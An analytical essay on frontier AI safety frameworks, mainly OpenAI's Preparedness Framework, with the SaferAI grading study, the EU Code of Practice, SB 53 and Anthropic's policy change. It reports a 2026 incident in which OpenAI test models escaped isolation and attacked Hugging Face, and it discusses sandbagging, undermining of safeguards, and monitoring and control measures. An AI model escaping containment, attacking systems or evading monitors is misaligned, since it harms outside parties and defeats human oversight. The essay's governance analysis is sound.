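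The risk also accumulates over repeated accidents. Suppose a new technology has 12 unlisted failure modes, people discover each one only when it causes an accident, and each accident has a 5% chance of being irreversible. The chance of getting through all 12 without an irreversible accident is 0.95^12, or about 54%. After six accidents, each followed by a sensible revision, people might easily conclude that the system works, with six failure modes still undiscovered.

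Regulators might have prevented some accidents by taking earlier warnings as seriously as the later accidents. There were two battery failures before the 787 flew, a near miss at Davis-Besse, and a tsunami calculation in TEPCO's files. But we know about these warnings because the accidents followed, and engineers also write many memos about dangers that never materialise. Acting on all of them would be expensive, and these cases don't show how to tell which ones to act on.

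Regulators can also require tests that deliberately cause the failure on a small scale, as the NTSB wanted the FAA to do with a battery cell. These tests provide the evidence an accident would, without most of the harm. Regulators can limit how many people are exposed at first, as in the advice to give a new drug to one volunteer before the others, or require protection that works whatever the cause of the failure, like the steel enclosure.

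Each of these measures has a limit. Engineers can only force a failure they have thought of, and a small trial won't reveal harm that appears slowly or only at scale. The enclosure helps only if it can withstand whatever happens inside it. Boeing's engineers could check that by setting fire to a battery, but nobody can run the equivalent test for a danger when a realistic test would itself cause irreversible harm.

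## Lists of dangers in frontier AI safety frameworks

Developers of the most capable AI models have tried to write criteria for severe dangers before an accident reveals those dangers. They publish these criteria in company policies called frontier safety frameworks, which list the dangers each developer tests for and what it does when a model reaches a threshold. Most frameworks cover only a few dangers, such as help with making biological weapons. Twelve companies had published a framework by the end of 2025, most of them after a 2024 summit in Seoul.

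### Thresholds and safeguards

Under a frontier AI safety framework, the developer names a danger, works out how a model could cause it, and describes how capable the model would have to be. It then tests each new model, and if one reaches that level, it has to add safeguards before going further. A model that reaches a danger threshold can therefore usually still be released with more protection, whereas a heater that fails its tilt test can't be sold. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* lists other features that the policies share, including conditions for halting development, a timetable for testing, and plans for updating the policy itself.

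Some required safeguards are open-ended. According to *All the lab's AI safety plans*, Anthropic's 2025 policy called for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most immediate risks from models pursuing misaligned goals and explains how the company has reduced them. This resembles a safety case more than a list.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework has two thresholds for each danger. In cybersecurity, a model reaches "High" if, for example, it can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-defended targets. It reaches "Critical" if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before it releases a High model, and while it is still developing a Critical one.

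OpenAI can't let a model try to shut down a power station to see whether it could, so it uses automated tests as proxies and decides in advance what score suggests that a model has reached a threshold. Suppose the test is 50 hacking exercises and the chosen score is 30 (both numbers are invented). If a model solves 31, a committee of OpenAI leaders called the Safety Advisory Group can recommend safeguards or ask human experts to investigate. OpenAI's top managers make the final decision. A model that solves only 29 may solve 35 next month with better tools, so OpenAI treats each round of testing as a lower bound on what the model can do.

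The committee uses judgement in applying this list, and OpenAI reviews the list and can change it, but it is nearly closed. A model with a dangerous ability outside the areas that OpenAI tracks can't reach a threshold for that ability, however dangerous it is.

### OpenAI's list from 2023 to 2025

OpenAI published the first version of its Preparedness Framework in December 2023, according to its *An Update on our Voluntary Commitments and Safety Frameworks* (2025). The framework tracked four dangers and graded each from low to critical. According to *OpenAI Preparedness Framework*, a summary from the time, OpenAI promised to repeat its tests at least every time the effective computing power used in training doubled. *A brief assessment of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework* praises this schedule. Researchers had seen a new ability emerge fully over a fivefold increase in computing power, so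 a dangerous one could conceivably emerge over a threefold increase or less, and a developer that tested less often might miss it.

In *On OpenAI's Preparedness Framework*, the blogger thezvi liked the separate thresholds for release and for further training. He warned that no group of testers can draw out a model's abilities as thoroughly as internet users will after release, so developers should allow for this when setting their thresholds.

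In 2023 OpenAI acknowledged that the four risk categories in its framework were almost certainly not exhaustive, and promised a continuing process to look for unknown kinds of catastrophic risk. In the April 2025 version of the framework, it instead promised to review its categories periodically or when it learned something significant. This is a weaker commitment, because a company can review its list without looking for new risks.

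The 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework divides dangers into tracked categories, which have thresholds, and research categories, which OpenAI studies but has not set thresholds for.

| Danger | December 2023 | April 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Cyberattacks | Tracked | Tracked |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Tracked | Tracked |
| Nuclear and radiological weapons | Tracked | Research |
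| AI that improves itself | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Tracked |
| AI that acts for long periods without direction, or copies itself and resists shutdown | Tracked, as part of "model autonomy" | Research |
| Persuasion | Tracked | Removed |

Two more research categories are sandbagging, in which a model deliberately does badly on a test, and undermining safeguards, for example by deceiving the people or software that monitor the model.

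OpenAI now tracks an ability only if the risk it creates meets five criteria:

- plausible: someone can identify how the ability would lead to severe harm
- measurable: OpenAI has, or can build, tests that closely track the potential for that harm
- severe: it could kill or gravely injure thousands of people, or cause hundreds of billions of dollars of damage
- net new: nobody could do the same thing, at that scale or cost, with tools available in about 2021
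- instantaneous or irremediable: people feel the harm at once, or have no feasible way to prevent it from following

The first two criteria depend on how well people understand a danger, so a danger that nobody has thought of can't meet them. The last can exclude a danger that people do understand. Suppose that hospitals around the world come to rely on AI models to check prescriptions, doctors slowly lose the habit of checking, and thousands of patients die over ten years. This harm would be severe but hard to measure in advance, and hospitals would have time to correct it. OpenAI has a practical reason for these criteria, since it can't set a useful threshold for something it can't measure, but they tend to keep a danger off the tracked list when people understand it least.

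OpenAI removed persuasion from the list altogether. It explained that the risks from persuasion did not fit the criteria for inclusion and that many of them needed solutions from society as a whole. According to OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025), the company would deal with them through the Model Spec (its document on how its models should behave), limits on political campaigning with its products, and investigations of misuse. This is a fairly good way to delete an item, because OpenAI recorded what it removed and why.

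In May 2026, OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to meet legal requirements in California and the European Union. It covers four dangers, including "harmful manipulation", which includes influence operations and election interference. This danger had come off OpenAI's earlier list a year before, when it did not meet the company's own criteria, and OpenAI put it on the new list because European regulators had it on theirs. OpenAI describes its approach to this danger as exploratory and has set no levels for it. The company thinks monitoring after release may work better than testing beforehand.

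### Grading twelve frameworks

*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025), written for the non-profit SaferAI, grades all twelve companies' frameworks on 65 weighted criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Overall scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%.

They also calculated a "peer ceiling" by taking the best score any company achieved on each criterion. For example, if one company scores 50% on the first of two equally weighted criteria and zero on the second, and another does the reverse, each averages 25% but the ceiling is 50%. A company could reach the ceiling by copying commitments others have made.

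| Part of the framework | Median score | Peer ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| Governance | 20% | 75% |
| Treating risks | 21% | 54% |
| Identifying risks | 16% | 47% |
| Analysing and evaluating risks | 17% | 39% |
| Overall | 18% | 54% |

Most companies scored near zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks. They named familiar categories, such as cyberattacks and weapons, but did not define a process for detecting others. This is perhaps the most important result for unforeseen failures, and it can't be excused by saying that nobody knows what to look for. A company could promise to give outside experts a month with each new model and no list of questions, then publish what they find. (That would be a process requirement.)

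The scores measure what companies have promised in writing. A company may search hard for new dangers without having promised to, or may promise to and not do it. Stelling and colleagues graded whether a commitment was present rather than how good it was, and they acknowledge that the scoring involved judgement. They published their reasoning for all 780 scores, so readers can check it.

The grading scheme is itself a fixed list of 65 criteria, which follows an earlier proposal led by one of the study's authors. A company that found a better way to manage risk might get no credit for it if none of the criteria covered it. If investors or regulators began to rely on the scores, companies could raise them by adding sentences to their frameworks without changing what they do. The study is more useful for finding gaps than for ranking companies whose scores are close.

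### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing two models in an environment that was supposed to be isolated. According to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*, the models acted without human instruction when they got out, connected to the internet and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data.

OpenAI called the incident unprecedented and a "warning shot". California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, who sued the company in November, called it "entirely foreseeable" (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). The 2025 Preparedness Framework partly supports both descriptions.

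| Part of the failure | What OpenAI had written down | What it had left out |
|---|---|---|
| The danger | Cyberattacks as a tracked category, and attacks that no human directs as a research category | Attacks that do less than severe harm |
| The stage of development | Safeguards before release and before large-scale internal use | A general duty to protect outsiders while testing a model below Critical |
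| The threshold | Safeguards throughout development for Critical models | Equivalent safeguards for models that OpenAI had not rated Critical |

OpenAI had described this hazard quite precisely before the failure. In the entry for cybersecurity, it warned that a model able to act on its own and bypass technical limits, such as isolated test environments, could compromise the company's ability to control every other risk.

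The Framework was weaker on when protections had to be in place. For a High cyber model, OpenAI required protection against misaligned behaviour before "large-scale internal deployment", but it is unclear whether a test counts as deployment. The Framework also allowed OpenAI to examine a model during development, but only if OpenAI had forecast a possible severe risk.

Testing also brings dangers of its own. To learn what a determined attacker could get from a model, OpenAI tests versions that almost never refuse a request, with the best tools available. That makes sense for measuring ability, but it can make a test more hazardous than ordinary use. A laboratory that sets fire to towels to test heaters needs a fireproof room, even if the heaters turn out to be safe. (This applies to such tests in general and is not an explanation of what went wrong in July.)

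The requirement for safeguards throughout development did not apply either, because OpenAI had not yet rated any model Critical. The break-in also did far less damage than the Framework's definition of severe harm requires.

OpenAI concentrated its monitoring where it assumed the risk was greatest. According to *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), it mainly monitored models that its staff were using and its most advanced reinforcement learning runs, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for success. It did not monitor every training and test run in which a model could use tools. Of the four ways a danger can get past a list, a false assumption therefore fits this case best. Adding more dangers to the list would probably not have helped, because the relevant one was already on it.

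Bonta's description seems right about the danger in general. According to CBS News, he claims that OpenAI had warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade. But knowing that a model might one day attack somebody is different from knowing that a particular test will let it do so. He also alleges that OpenAI ignored or missed signs that its agents had escaped the test environment before. If a court finds this is true, it will be much harder to call the attack unforeseen.

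### Astra and the Critical threshold

The list worked better for another model that summer, because the tests covered the right danger and gave a warning before release. OpenAI announced on 7 August, in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), that it could not rule out Critical cyber ability in Astra, a model it had not yet released. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that OpenAI slowed Astra's development and paused internal work that did not meet stricter security requirements, as its framework required.

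OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published on 1 September, confirmed that Astra was the company's first Critical model. In 2025 OpenAI had said that it expected to update the Framework before any model reached Critical, but no new version came out before Astra reached that threshold. OpenAI had also said that it would halt development of a Critical model until it had specified safeguards that met a Critical standard.

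OpenAI described stronger safeguards in its August posts. It continued some Astra training and testing under its strictest controls and kept a significant number of other jobs paused. OpenAI kept its promise to halt if those controls amount to a Critical standard, but the 2025 Framework doesn't define one, so an outsider can't tell from the text whether it did.

### What OpenAI changed after July

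On 18 August, OpenAI announced that it had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on the latest models it meant to release, and that its largest planned run was still on hold. It said it needed an approach that "builds on and extends beyond the current Preparedness Framework", and promised to "evolve" the Framework. Reporters put this more strongly. Constantin's *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (2026) described a rewrite, and eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026) claimed the company had admitted its rulebook was outdated.

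The new monitoring is a bigger change than that wording suggests. It covers all reinforcement learning and testing with tools for models above a certain level of ability, and checks for unauthorised access, data theft, destructive behaviour and attempts to defeat safeguards. These are broad descriptions of what a model does, so staff don't have to predict which ability or test will cause trouble. Staff are supposed to pause the activity if they can't establish within 30 minutes that one of the most serious alerts is false. OpenAI estimates that the monitoring uses roughly 20% as much computing power as the activity it monitors.

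A rule to stop when in doubt is useful against unfamiliar failures because nobody has to explain an alarm before acting on it. But it works only if the monitoring detects something and half an hour is soon enough.

OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. It calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and says the company is working on a framework to codify the practice. The proposal answers part of the complaint that developers argue for safety only after they have built a model.

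By November, OpenAI had divided a model's life into three stages: research in isolated environments, use by employees, and release to customers (*Managing frontier AI risk*, 2026). A model needs a safety review before each new stage. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during research, when it knows least about the model's behaviour, and more on the model's training and limits on its access later on.

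The research stage now has its own protections whether or not a model is Critical, which addresses the gap that the July incident exposed. OpenAI also has teams of its strongest models continually try to break out of the new environments. This is a good way to find weaknesses its engineers haven't imagined, although those models may share blind spots with the ones they are testing.

The governance is less definite. OpenAI's November post says the Safety Advisory Group "may" review decisions about whether the protections are sufficient. Under the 2025 Framework, the group is responsible for assessing the safeguards on any release the Framework covers. The two texts don't cover exactly the same decisions, but an outsider can't tell from "may" which decisions the group will review.

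As of early December 2026, OpenAI does not appear to have published a new version of its Preparedness Framework since April 2025. A company spokesperson mentioned a new framework in a statement quoted in the Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026), but that framework is for identifying when AI agents act against the company's instructions or goals. The most important changes since July are in separate posts, although the Preparedness Framework is supposed to bring the rules together.

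### Outside assessors

In November OpenAI agreed to give four outside organisations access to its models and internal systems. The company hopes they will "uncover failures we may not have anticipated", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. One of them, Transluce, will look for gaps in OpenAI's tests of whether its models behave as intended. Another, Apollo Research, will examine whether models could covertly work against their developers and whether the safeguards would detect it.

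Apollo's assessment is partly open and partly fixed. According to thezvi's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, a team of six will spend four months checking four claims, including that training did not reward models for subverting safeguards. The team can also report questions it was unable to assess. OpenAI can ask the team to leave out confidential information, but not to leave out a finding just because it is unfavourable.

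thezvi welcomes the choice of assessors but argues that the arrangement falls short of a promise by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, to give outside evaluators the same access as employees. This matters for unforeseen failures. An assessor who receives the files needed to check four claims is less likely to come across a fifth problem than someone who can wander through the company's records.

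### Limits based on general ability

Around the beginning of December, Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed that AI companies agree on shared limits to how far their systems may exceed human abilities. According to People Matters' *OpenAI proposes limits on superintelligence to preserve human control*, a developer would have to show that it had sufficient safeguards before passing each threshold. The companies could raise the limits as safety techniques improved.

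OpenAI suggested basing the thresholds partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. Suppose a model gives the two words it has to predict probabilities of 1/2 and 1/8. The negative base-2 logarithms of these probabilities are 1 and 3, which average 2, so the perplexity is 2², or 4. A better model gives higher probabilities to the words that actually come next, so its perplexity is lower.

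This approach doesn't depend on naming every danger. A model with unusually low perplexity would face a review even if nobody could say what harm it might do. The AI Act's training compute threshold works similarly. The safeguards would still have to suit the dangers. OpenAI proposed that the first threshold focus on whether people can monitor the model, because monitoring becomes harder as models improve.

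Perplexity is a doubtful proxy for danger. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits that perplexity is hard to compare between companies and does not capture gains from techniques such as step-by-step reasoning. A developer could therefore make a model much more capable without crossing a perplexity threshold. OpenAI's published figures also come from its own internal code, so outsiders can't verify them. OpenAI's proposal does not specify who would enforce the limits.

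### The EU Code of Practice

Developers can sign the EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, published in 2025, to show that they meet the AI Act's extra duties for models with systemic risk. Signatories must assess four specified risks: cyberattacks, loss of control, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, taking into account possible harm to public health, safety, fundamental rights and society, as well as what they know about the model and about incidents with similar models.

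In principle, requiring both a list and a search for other dangers is better than requiring either alone. Even a careless developer has to test for the four known dangers, and no developer can stop there. But it is much easier to check whether a developer tested for cyberattacks than whether it searched properly for dangers nobody has named.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the public summary of its framework under the Code, covers the four specified risks and no others. The public can't tell whether the company searched and found no other danger that qualified or did not search very hard, though regulators may be able to tell from the full version. OpenAI also counts only "foreseeable and material" risks of severe harm, which raises the same difficulty as the word "recognized" in American workplace law.

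Signatories could improve their frameworks by publishing the dangers they considered and rejected, with reasons. OpenAI did this for persuasion in 2025, so outsiders could disagree with its decision.

### California's SB 53

California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53), which became law in 2025, requires large developers to publish a framework that covers their internal use of models as well as public releases. Stelling and colleagues report that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, although it is unclear what counts as a violation.

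This lets each company fit its criteria to its own models, and lets the state enforce promises that used to be voluntary. But it also rewards vagueness, because a promise to "consider appropriate action" is much harder to break than a promise to pause training within a day of a serious alarm. The fine will not always deter companies either. If a pause would cost a company $100 million in sales (an invented figure), breaking the promise and paying $1 million would be cheaper, unless the damage to its reputation were large.

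The *Frontier Governance Framework* is also OpenAI's framework under SB 53. It covers the company's released models and, "in some cases", internal models that might get round oversight. It is legally debatable whether that includes the July tests.

Bonta sued OpenAI on 16 November, claiming, according to CBS News, that it had created a public nuisance and broken California's Unfair Competition Law. Neither CBS News nor the Associated Press mentioned a claim under SB 53. Nuisance and unfair competition laws work much like residual clauses, and they may also allow a stronger remedy. Bonta wants the court to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up any profits from the ones he considers risky. OpenAI replied that the lawsuit singles it out over a problem every major AI developer has identified.

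### Rewriting commitments

Developers have good reasons to keep their frameworks flexible. They don't know what next year's models will do, and a detailed rule written in 2023 might require a useless test or forbid a better safeguard. OpenAI changed its monitoring within weeks of the July incident. The changes would have taken far longer if each one had needed a new law.

But a company can use the same freedom to weaken a rule just before it becomes burdensome. Stelling and colleagues found that companies had weakened several commitments or made them less specific without a clear justification, and that most used phrases such as "may consider" for major decisions, including whether to pause development. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors, who might have noticed when a practice no longer matched the text.

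Anthropic, which had the highest score in the study, rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy in February 2026. That month, Semafor reported that the company had dropped its pledge to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards. Under the new policy, it would not pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors. The new version relies instead on published safety roadmaps and risk reports.

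The change is defensible if a pause by one careful developer would let less careful ones overtake it, because total risk might then be higher than if the careful developer had continued. However, a promise to pause is most useful when a developer would otherwise be reluctant to pause, and competition is the main reason for that reluctance. Few companies will be sure that their lead is large enough for them to pause without being overtaken.

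OpenAI's 2025 Framework has a narrower exception. If another developer releases a dangerous model without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may relax its own, but only if doing so doesn't meaningfully increase the overall risk. It must acknowledge the change publicly and remain more protective than the other developer. These conditions make it harder for OpenAI to weaken its safeguards quietly, but they still tie its standard partly to that of its least careful competitor. Stelling and colleagues warn that if several companies judge risk relative to one another, their standards could all fall.

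Companies' actions can also differ from their promises. InfoCom reports that Anthropic later delayed the initial training of new advanced models by six weeks, which it said was unrelated to any safety incident. OpenAI paused the training and testing of its most capable models in September, which weakened its competitive position somewhat. Neither decision shows what the company would do next time, when a rival may be further ahead.

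Worrall's objection to standards that define their own success applies to these frameworks. A company that can edit its framework before breaking it could comply with every version while becoming less safe. SB 53 helps a little by requiring a developer that makes a material change to publish the new text and its reasons within 30 days. Outsiders would also need a measure that the company doesn't control, such as the number of times its models have attacked or entered other people's systems. Bonta says there are 80 known incidents, but for now such counts depend heavily on what the companies disclose.

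### Values for unfamiliar situations

Thresholds, monitoring and isolation restrict a model from outside. OpenAI also hopes that its models will behave well in situations that no rule covers. In the 2025 Framework, one possible argument for a model's safety is that the model "consistently applies human values in novel settings" without instructions.

OpenAI has since reorganised the Model Spec, its document on model behaviour, around a few general values, partly to guide models in unfamiliar situations. Australia made a similar choice when it judged nursing homes by 31 broad items instead of hundreds of narrow ones. A model with only a list of forbidden targets might attack a company that isn't on the list, but a general value of not harming others applies to every company.

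The Australian inspectors were experienced and already shared much of their understanding of neglect and dignity. A developer can write a value clearly and still train a model that doesn't hold it, or that interprets it strangely in a situation unlike its training. Testers can check the model's behaviour only in the situations they think of. OpenAI said in its November post that it cannot yet fully rely on a model's alignment to prevent harm, which is why it trains its most advanced models without live access to the internet.
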